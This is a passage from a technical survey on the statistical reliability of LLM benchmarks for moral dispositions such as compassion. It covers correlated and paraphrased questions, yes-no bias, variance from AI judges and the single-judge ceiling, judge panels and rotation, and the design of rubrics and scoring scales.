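Comparisons on shared questions become harder to interpret with more than two models. MORU's ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally compassionate, separate tests at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to this case by using a single statistical model for all the scores, and checks this approach on data from six language models and 1,497 questions.

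### Translations, templates and paraphrases

The formulas above assume that questions are independent. Translations violate this assumption, because a model that handles the English version of a question well will probably handle the Malay version well too. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, contains 250 problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points by treating these as independent, and 1.62 points by grouping the versions of each problem. The 2,500 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, grouping tripled the standard error. On another reading test, grouping increased it by only 10%, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

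Didenko and colleagues quote a formula that survey researchers use for this loss. If each group has m questions that correlate with one another at ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + ρ·(m − 1) times as large as it would be with independent questions. MORU's 201 questions are 67 scenarios, each in three languages. If the three versions of a scenario correlate at 0.5, the average over all 201 questions is about as precise as one over 100 independent questions. If they correlate at 0.9, the equivalent number is about 72. The true number may be lower, because about half the scenarios share one story about life on Europa.

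The choice of unit of analysis can decide whether a result counts as significant. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same scenarios in English and Russian and compared their scores on two scales of cultural values, for 22 comparisons in total. After a correction for multiple tests, 11 of the differences between languages were significant when they treated every response as a separate observation, but none were when they used the scenario as the unit.

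Templates that swap one animal or profession for another are likely to have the same problem. But a small edit can also create a new moral question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and edited them to spell out the benefits of breaking it, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as changing "hostages" to "your family". Most of the 22 models shifted by an average of 5 to 15 points towards breaking the rule. These versions describe different situations, so they are not paraphrases and are worth including in a benchmark. Versions of the same basic scenario still belong in one group when the benchmark's builders calculate the standard error.

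Paraphrases add even less. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether further training had changed a model's behaviour. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six paraphrases, but counted each question only once in the statistics. Most of the noise came from the models being tested rather than the AI judge, so more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

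The formula for nested phrasings from generalizability theory shows why a new question is worth more than a new paraphrase. With N answers in total and n_p paraphrases of each question, the error from these two sources is

(n_p·σ²(model×question) + σ²(model×phrasing within question)) / N

For a fixed number of answers, the standard error is smallest with one phrasing per question. Suppose the variance between questions is 0.06 and the variance between phrasings of the same question is 0.03. Then 30 questions in six phrasings each give a standard error of 4.7 points, while 180 questions in one phrasing each give 2.2. Paraphrases make sense when good questions are scarce, since a paraphrase is much easier to write than a new question, or when the benchmark's builders want to measure how much wording matters.

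### What a decomposition of MMLU shows

Messing estimated the contributions of questions and prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The analysis used 200 questions, four versions of the instructions and three models:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Differences between questions within a category | 72.2% |
| Models doing unusually well or badly on particular questions | 10.5% |
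| Differences between categories | 7.7% |
| Differences between models | 6.7% |
| All prompt terms together | 2.7% |

Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

Messing then compared three plans that used the same number of model calls. The first two used a single prompt. One asked each question three times, and the other asked each question once and so covered more questions. The third, guided plan started with a pilot of 30 questions and used the estimated variances to decide what to add next. It added new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and only then added prompts. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the guided plan, depending on the number of calls. The second plan stopped improving once it had used every question, and with more calls the guided plan had about half its error.

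Most of the 72.2% would cancel in a comparison between models on the same questions. The rest, which reflects models' particular strengths and weaknesses, is still about four times as large as all the prompt terms together. So questions matter more than prompts for rankings too, at least on this test.

The small share of variance due to prompts also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth version that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it ran on and were cut short. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%, so one defective instruction can add more variance than all the ordinary differences in wording.

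Messing found that reruns alone also understate the error on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks. The published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of those tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing included variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

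The wording of the instructions could affect a model's answers to moral questions more than its answers to MMLU questions. A capable model will often find the correct answer to an MMLU question however the instructions are worded, but many moral questions have no agreed answer.

### Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents answer each item with a number, for example to show how much they agree that "It can never be right to kill a human being." The researchers presented each item separately and ran every test five times.

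They then made three kinds of change that should not affect the answers, and measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed the same. First, they rephrased every item with GPT-5 and corrected the results by hand. Because even careful rephrasing can slightly alter meaning, they also gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. Most models were about as consistent as the people. The clearest exceptions were two small Gemma models, which fell below the human range on the racism test in all five runs.

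Most models kept at least 75% of their answers when the end of the prompt changed from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test. A model that picked among five options at random would keep 20%. Repeating the test with the options in their original order would not reveal this sensitivity to order.

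The researchers also compared the models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. For sexism, they had each model write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women and counted the stereotyped words. For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, each model gave advice on realistic dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

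The questionnaire scores related to one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and were negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more of that bias in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community.

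Jung and colleagues tested only one behaviour for each trait and used only 16 models in these comparisons, too few to firmly establish a negative relationship. Still, the results don't support using the questionnaires as a guide to behaviour. The researchers suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a letter does not, and that fixed answer options may distort the results. Twenty more paraphrases of each statement would have made the scores more stable without solving either problem, so realistic tasks would be more useful additions.

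### Yes-no bias in moral judgment

Someone who approves of an action should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". AI models often give the same answer to both. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) investigated why, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models. The study tested 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting and collected about 1.35 million answers.

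Huang's method separates a model's view from its reaction to the form of the question. Suppose a model says yes 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of sacrificing one person to save five, and says no 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes the sacrifice. The average, 55%, estimates how often it favours the sacrifice, and the 50-point difference measures its bias towards answering "no". A benchmark that asked only one of these questions would report either 30% or 80%, depending on which it used.

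A pull towards "no" might really be a pull towards whichever option comes last, so Huang also swapped the printed order. A further test replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, to find out whether a model prefers to affirm a statement whatever word it must use to do so. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, but the causes differed:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A pull towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and a pull towards the last option for −0.21.
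- GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had an apparent bias of only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary check that reverses the question. With neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict.

Reasoning reduced only some of these biases. They were strongest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and disappeared where it strongly favored one answer. This may partly explain why prompts matter so little on MMLU, where a capable model usually strongly favors one answer. Moral benchmarks tend to include hard cases, where the form of the question affects answers most.

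More questions in the same format would not solve the problem. The pull towards "no" is shared across questions, so it belongs to the model×phrasing term, which only more phrasings can reduce. Builders can add phrasings without collecting extra answers by reversing the wording or the order of the options for half of the questions. For the same reason as Miller, Huang based all the intervals on the dilemmas, with at most 18 in any comparison. The 1.35 million answers gave stable estimates for those dilemmas but did not increase the number of dilemmas in the sample.

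### GYROval's four changes

Didenko and colleagues studied larger changes to the questions. GYROval consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. It measures where models stand on two scales of cultural values, one from sacred to secular and the other from obedient to emancipative. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging others' behaviour. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

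| What changed | Effect on scores | Average rank correlation, obedient–emancipative | Average rank correlation, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | No significant difference | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language | About 3 points for a typical model | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | Up to 21 points | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | Up to 22 points | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. A benchmark that mostly used one role would therefore give very different results from one that mostly used another.

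Didenko and colleagues emphasise that the rankings agreed more than chance would predict under all four changes, but that is a low standard for a ranking. The models at the extremes mostly kept their places, but T-Lite ranked 19th on one scale in one role and 4th in another. Much of the instability comes from having few questions. Each theme has only 16 scenarios per scale, and they calculated that even if theme made no difference to the true ranking, the correlation between themes on the sacred–secular scale would average only 0.44, close to the observed 0.41. But role did have a real effect, since the correlation between roles on that scale was 0.35, well below the 0.56 that a perfectly stable ranking would have produced.

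The benchmark also shows how little repeats can add. Most models answered each scenario 30 times, for 6,750 responses in all, but the answers hardly varied at a temperature of 0. Treating the repeats as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

GYROval does not show how wording affects models' answers, because Didenko and colleagues did not rephrase the scenarios. They also kept the options in a fixed order. Where they could identify the secular or emancipative option, it came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look more secular and emancipative than it is. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details are no longer available.

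### Forced choices and free answers

Huang's study offers the most direct evidence on whether the form of a question matters less when models answer freely. Models stated in their own words what they would do, and two AI judges from different model families recorded which option each model had chosen. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never recorded opposite decisions. For a typical configuration, the results correlated at 0.87 with ratings of the same dilemmas on numerical scales, and equally well with yes-or-no answers averaged over both versions of the question.

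Free answers offer no "yes", "no" or first option to favour, so they avoid a bias that can be very large in forced choices. A carefully balanced set of forced choices gives much the same result but takes more planning. A single yes-or-no question about each dilemma is the format to avoid.

These studies do not show whether free answers are also less sensitive to the wording of the scenario itself. Huang kept the stories the same throughout, and Jung and colleagues rephrased items only with fixed options. Messing found that wording contributed under 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate, but this was the wording of the instructions to the judges. An experiment that paraphrased the same scenarios with both free answers and fixed options would answer the question.

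Earlier comparisons of multiple-choice and open questions conflict. Didenko and colleagues cite Moore and others, who found models fairly consistent between the two formats. They also cite another benchmark, STONIC, in which the median correlation between models' answers to a values questionnaire and their free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. The formats may sometimes measure different things, in which case averaging their results would hide the difference.

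Free answers also give the judge more to do. Huang's judges only had to record which of two actions a model had chosen. A judge on a compassion benchmark has to decide whether an answer shows enough concern to pass, which is itself a forced choice, often about a borderline case.

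## The case for more judges

AI judges, like people, disagree about whether an answer shows enough concern, so the choice of judge can change a benchmark's results. The main argument for a larger panel is that a single judge introduces an error that adding questions cannot reduce. ANIMA uses one judge, and MORU averages two. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how well models align with values in different contexts, takes the middle verdict of three judges from different companies. Anthropic also used three judges from three companies when it tested a new version of Petri, its automated tool for alignment audits.

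### How a judge can favour one model

A judge's overall leniency cancels out when models are compared, but a model×judge interaction does not, because it affects some models' scores more than others. For example, one judge may give higher scores to answers that weigh several moral views, and another to answers that make a firm recommendation. If model A usually writes the first kind of answer and model B the second, the judges will disagree about which model is more compassionate, and adding questions will not resolve the disagreement.

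*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support that scores empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness from 1 to 5. Five models answered the questions, and the same five judged all the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by 1.45 points when Claude was the judge, by 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, by 0.29 with GPT-5.2 itself and by 0.16 with Llama 3.3 70B. It lost by 0.18 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Leniency alone cannot explain these differences, because a judge equally lenient to both models would not change the gap between them.

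The largest gap came from a judge scoring its own answers. Its answers might in fact be better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. In this study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. This bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer, so hiding the names does not fix it.

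Excluding models from judging themselves would remove only a small part of the model×judge interaction. In Anand's data, self-preference explains between 0.8% and 4.8% of that variance. Most of the disagreement between judges is about other models' answers.

An average over judges can hide these preferences. On MORU, the Inspect Evals benchmark with two judges, the two highest-scoring models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and one of the judges was GPT-5-nano. The GPT models may well be better, but checking whether the other judge agreed would require separate scores from each judge. As a precaution, *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, checked how accurately each candidate judge scored several groups of answers, including those from three particular models, and rated each judge by its accuracy on its worst group. It then used a single judge that was almost as accurate as the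 best one and cost $1.91 to run instead of $156.12.

### The single-judge ceiling

With one judge, the relative error variance is

σ²(model×question)/n_q + σ²(model×judge) + σ²(model×question×judge)/n_q + σ²(residual)/(n_q·n_r)

Three of the four terms have the number of questions in the denominator, so they shrink towards zero as builders add questions. The model×judge term does not change, because the judge brings the same preferences to every question. With unlimited questions, the reliability therefore approaches

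single-judge ceiling = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model×judge))

and the minimum detectable difference approaches 1.96·√(2·σ²(model×judge)).

Suppose models' compassion scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a judge's preferences for particular models have a standard deviation of 3. The ceiling on reliability is then 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74, and no number of questions will let this judge reliably detect a gap of less than 8.3 points between two models. A second judge halves the model×judge variance and raises the ceiling to 0.85.

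The formula also gives the smallest panel that can reach a target reliability ρ with unlimited questions. If the single-judge ceiling is C, the panel needs at least

n_j = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [(1 − C)/C]

judges. For a target of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.6, this comes to 2.7, so the panel needs three. With a realistic number of questions it needs more.

### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling follows from standard generalizability theory, but its height has to be estimated from data. Anand published an analysis of about 350,000 judgments in September 2026. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. None of the four question sets concerns moral dispositions. Three are samples of general chatbot requests from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and Anand built the fourth by keeping the questions on which systems' scores differed most.

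Six of the judges were current models, from two companies and at three levels of capability. Anand added the other three to study how judges vary: a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind used in published work, and a second copy of one of the six, served through another provider. The table shows the ceilings with and without these three, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three repeats.

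| Question set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

Every ceiling is below 0.8 with all nine judges, but three of the four are above 0.8 with only the six current judges. Anand concedes that whether a ceiling is high enough to be usable therefore depends on the choice of judges, and treats the result from the six as the main one because nobody would use the other three. There is a ceiling with either set of judges.

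Even the remaining failure is uncertain. MT-Bench's ceiling of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data do not establish that a single current judge falls short of 0.8. It is safer to conclude that a single judge can be adequate for one set of questions and poor for another, so a builder has to measure which is the case.

The figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench also needs some explanation. With 30 questions, the model×question term alone uses up almost nine-tenths of the error that a reliability of 0.8 allows, so the panel has to be huge to fit its own error into the remainder. Adding questions reduces the number of judges sharply. Anand's variance components for MT-Bench, with all nine judges and a single run, give these reliabilities:

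| Questions | 1 judge | 2 judges | 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Two judges with 30 questions do about as well as one judge with 400, using less than a sixth of the scoring calls. But five judges with 30 questions still fall short of a reliability of 0.8, and more than tripling the questions is enough to reach it. Anand's advice to add judges before questions is good for a benchmark that already has a hundred questions and one judge, but less suitable for one with 26 questions. On MT-Bench, Anand found that the best numbers of questions and judges both grew with the number of scoring calls available: 30 questions and 4 judges for 120 calls, 60 and 6 for 360, and 108 and 10 for 1,080, with a single run each time.

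These ceilings are probably too high for a ranking of models. Some of the differences between Anand's 42 systems come from their prompt configurations rather than from the models. When Anand treated the models as the objects of measurement, MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges fell from 0.600 to 0.404 and AlpacaEval 2's from 0.706 to 0.567. Larger panels also do little to resolve near-ties. A single judge puts two neighbouring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges do hardly better.

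A standard error that accounts only for the choice of questions, such as the one in Miller's formula, leaves out the model×judge term. In Anand's data, intervals based on such standard errors were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

The evidence closest to a moral benchmark comes from MindEval, where Zhu and colleagues' published average scores imply a single-judge ceiling of about 0.74. The same calculation for their MT-Bench results gives about 0.58, close to Anand's 0.60. Both estimates are rough because they use only five models and five judges, and one model scored far below the others, which makes the differences between models look larger. The ceiling also depends on the scoring method. Anand found much higher ceilings when judges compared two answers directly and when they followed MT-Bench's own instructions.

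Replacing AI judges with people would not necessarily raise the ceiling. Anand compared the two on a set of news summaries and related each group's model×judge variance to the real differences between systems. The ratios imply a ceiling of about 0.9 for one AI judge, 0.75 for one expert and 0.60 for one crowd worker. The comparison uses a single, dated task that may make AI judges look better than they are, and it covers only how consistently judges rank systems.

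### Leniency and absolute scores

Two other studies report very large judge effects, but much of what they measure is leniency, which cancels out when models are compared. In one of them, Messing's analysis of AILuminate, leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance, judges' reactions to particular answers for 16.7%, and the combination of judge and instructions for 12.4%. The wording of the instructions had little effect on its own.

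Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not isolate the model×judge interaction. Each item is one model's answer to one prompt, so a judge's preference for a particular model is mixed into the 16.7%.

The case for more judges is strong when the goal is to estimate the safety rating itself. Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. On the same budget, using fewer questions to pay for more judges would cut it by only 9%.

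Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's average score on MT-Bench when one judge scored one answer to each question. This is partly because averaging over the benchmark's 80 questions divides the other sources of variance by 80 but does not reduce the variance from using a single judge. They analysed each model separately, so their judge variance includes both a judge's general leniency and any special treatment of that model. Based on their published averages, leniency makes up about 61% of the judge variance on MT-Bench and 54% on MindEval. The rest, which is still substantial, comes from judges treating particular models differently, and this limits how reliable rankings can be.

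Zhu and colleagues propose a way to get the benefit of a panel with no more scoring than a single judge would do. The evaluator shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in rotation, so that only one judge scores each answer. With five judges and one answer per question, the first judge scores the answer to the first question, the second judge scores the answer to the second, and so on. If each judge scores equally often, the judges' average leanings balance out exactly as they would in the full panel.

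When more scoring calls are available per question, the next judge scores a fresh answer on each new call. The table compares this with three alternatives, where B is the number of calls per question and K is the number of judges in the panel. It omits the error from the choice of questions, which is the same for all four. The last column shows how often the top model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's choice when B was 5.

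| Assignment of judges | Error variance | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | σ²(judge) + [σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)]/(n_q·B) | 51% |
| A random judge scores each fresh answer | [σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(residual)]/(n_q·B) | 33% |
| All judges score the same answers | [K·σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)]/(n_q·B) | 27% |
| Judges rotate over fresh answers | [σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)]/(n_q·B) | 20% |

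Raising the budget to 50 calls per question cut the last figure to 0.2%, but a single judge still disagreed with the panel about half the time. On MindEval, a single judge picked a different top model 20% of the time, while the other three methods never did.

Rotation is compared here with the average of the same five judges, so it cannot remove a bias that all five share. It also protects less against odd reactions to single answers than having all five judges score every answer, because only one judge sees each answer. When comparing models, it makes sense to have the same judge score a given question for every model, so that the judge's leniency on that question cancels too.

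A judge's leniency matters most for pass marks and for comparisons over time. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 AI judges marked essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their severity differed by as much as 219 points. Replacing a judge with another version of the same model shifted the marks in all five cases tested, by up to 133 points. One provider withdrew access to a judge during the study.

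Changing the judge can still leave the ranking intact. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which tested models in emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues, replaced its judge with Gemini 2.5 and found that the absolute scores changed but the ranking was stable. Correcting for a judge's leniency is hard because leniency depends on the task. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

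### How independent the judges are

Dividing the model×judge variance by the number of judges assumes that each judge has separate preferences, which isn't true of two copies of the same judge. When Anand served one model through two providers, the two copies disagreed about systems only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did.

Asking the same judge again adds little for the same reason. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly the errors in a judge's repeated verdicts correlate. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family on one dataset, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The formula for the loss of precision from translated questions applies here as well: n judges whose errors correlate at ρ are worth about

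n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. Five verdicts from a Qwen3 judge are therefore worth about 1.05 independent ones, and five from a MiniMax judge about 1.3.

Different models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping.

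| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompt formats each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

As a panel grows, the number of independent judges it is equivalent to approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With the correlation in Kohli's panel, that limit is 2.6. The first five of Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 90% as many independent judges as the full panel. *RoPoLL* (2026), with a pool of 13 judges, similarly found that gains levelled off at about three.

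Anand measured how much judges disagree with one another, and found that averaging several judges reduced the model×judge variance almost exactly as the theory predicts. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues compared judges with verdicts taken as correct, which also reveals mistakes the judges share, so their findings need not contradict Anand's. If every judge prefers longer answers, that preference never appears as error in Anand's coefficients, however large the panel. On the three public question sets, length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between Anand's systems.

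Because judges share errors, it is also wrong to count each vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one category of a benchmark and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of the draws, the result was significant when they counted all 1,000 votes separately but not when they counted each pair once.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different companies are more independent than judges from the same company. Anand had five open-weight models judge the same material and found that they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how much of the scale each judge used. *SynthAVE* likewise reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the most capable judges, whose errors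 correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Gemini models.

Mixing judges of different capability helped more in their tests. The errors of frontier and small open judges correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than three frontier judges alone. Anand's ceilings also fell when the panel included weaker models. A weak judge makes different mistakes partly because it makes more of them, so a judge's independence is a reason to add it only if it is also competent.

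A panel of judges from several families is still the better choice for a moral benchmark, although it may look less reliable. Judges from one family may share a view of what compassion requires, and their agreement then raises the reliability coefficient without making the scores more accurate. Anand found that mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed. Mixing them does expose more of the disagreement, so the analysis can count it as error.

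### When one judge may be enough

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues against large panels. Six AI judges graded written answers against detailed criteria. The average reliability was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for panels of six, and the worst pair reached 0.869. The study concludes that one judge is enough, and that a second is an inexpensive safeguard against happening to choose a poor one.

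The flat average of 0.92 probably describes individual judges, since the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.96 for the combined score of two judges who each have a reliability of 0.92. If so, one judge was already good enough for this task, though a second would still make the combined score more reliable.

Pass-or-fail checks give moral benchmarks some of the same advantage over a general score from 0 to 5. But moral criteria can still leave a lot to the judge's discretion. For epistemic humility, Brazilek and Tidmarsh have ANIMA's judge decide whether an answer avoids "unwarranted certainty" about animal welfare, and two competent judges could disagree about how much certainty the evidence on fish or insects warrants. Builders can measure how much such disagreement affects a ranking by running a pilot in which several judges score the same answers from every model. They can then publish each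 judge's scores separately.

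## The case for changing the scoring and the questions

Adding questions and judges makes a benchmark more reliable by reducing the error in its scores. Its builders can also raise reliability by changing the questions and scoring so that real differences between models show up more clearly. On this view, the numbers of questions and judges matter less than how well each question and verdict distinguishes one model from another.

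*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that the reliability of a single judge was 0.466 on six exam questions, mostly essays, that had no published marking criteria, compared with at least 0.94 on the other questions. The judges disagreed about these answers no more than about most others, but they gave every answer nearly the same mark. The standard deviation of the average marks was 0.043 of full marks, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. Adding judges would have measured these small differences more precisely but would not have made them larger.

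### Instructions and reference answers

Anand's main experiment used a generic instruction to rate overall quality from 0 to 5. Anand then rescored MT-Bench as its makers designed it, using their template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers from GPT-4 for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The comparison below covers the 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 judges that both versions share.

| Measure | Generic scoring | MT-Bench's own scoring |
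|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from differences between systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Reliability with one judge and 30 questions | 0.483 | 0.685 |
| Single-judge ceiling | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 questions | 18 | 3 |
| Minimum detectable difference, on a 0–5 scale | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Changing the scoring raised the ceiling almost as much as dropping the three unusual judges did, and it required no extra scoring calls. The detectable difference fell by only 8%, so most of the gain came from larger differences between systems rather than from smaller errors.

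Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so the result doesn't show which helped. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* suggests that the reference answers matter most. On twelve exam questions, reliability was 0.880 with the full marking scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and the judges became more generous. They could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves.

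Moral benchmarks may therefore gain less than MT-Bench did. The question of whether a city should relocate its foxes has no official answer, and a judge cannot work one out as it can in mathematics. The exam essays had no official answers either, and their average marks stayed within 0.04 of one another even with a 26-level marking scheme.

Builders can still use written answers to check a moral scale. For *MoReBench*, experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning about 30 dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly between the three levels. High-quality reasoning that other experts wrote for the opposite conclusions scored about the same (0.55 against 0.53), so the scoring did not noticeably favour one side. A compassion benchmark could include callous, adequate and excellent answers to check its scale, and could also show them to the judge as examples. These studies don't show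 whether such examples would help a judge as much as an official answer does.

### Pass-or-fail criteria

Many moral benchmarks, including ANIMA, narrow the judge's task by replacing the overall rating with specific criteria. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, different judges' scores had a correlation of 0.35 when the judges rated a few broad dimensions and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist of five to eight criteria for each question.

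Two judges can agree perfectly about a criterion that every model meets, so agreement between judges does not guarantee that the criteria distinguish models. In a pilot with five systems and one judge, Anand found that a checklist separated the systems about four times worse than an overall rating did, and dropped the checklist.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also discard information. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. An answer that barely shows enough concern for an animal and one that shows a great deal both pass. If training pushes every passing answer further above the cutoff and every failing answer further below it, no verdict changes. Cole recommends at least three grades (fully met, partially met and not met) because a second cutoff makes such changes visible. Cole's statistical model roughly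 fitted answers to mathematics and science questions but failed on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose open-ended answers are closer to moral advice.

Very fine scales seem to add little. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale modestly raised the reliability of ratings of how natural, coherent and engaging a conversation was, to between 0.90 and 0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six AI judges score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between people and AI judges was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 (0.853) and lowest on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.805). The pattern was the same for items from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios (0.891 and 0.843), but on MT-Bench the scale from 0 to 10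 worked best. Because the study used only 25 items from each benchmark, it is modest evidence for any particular scale.

A more serious objection is that scoring by criteria rewards answers that merely mention the listed points. *MoReBench* has 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. This correction is harsh because a model that writes twice as much loses half its score, even if the extra text is useful.

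Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that good moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. On 100 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5% when it answered normally. When Zhu and Lazar asked it to write a marking scheme instead, it covered 86.2% of the experts' considerations. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule on generality. Rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the ten models on MORU.

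The argument about listing considerations is weaker for dispositions than for reasoning ability. A model that doesn't mention insects' welfare to the farmer in ANIMA's question about aphids has failed to show the disposition, even if it could list that consideration on request.

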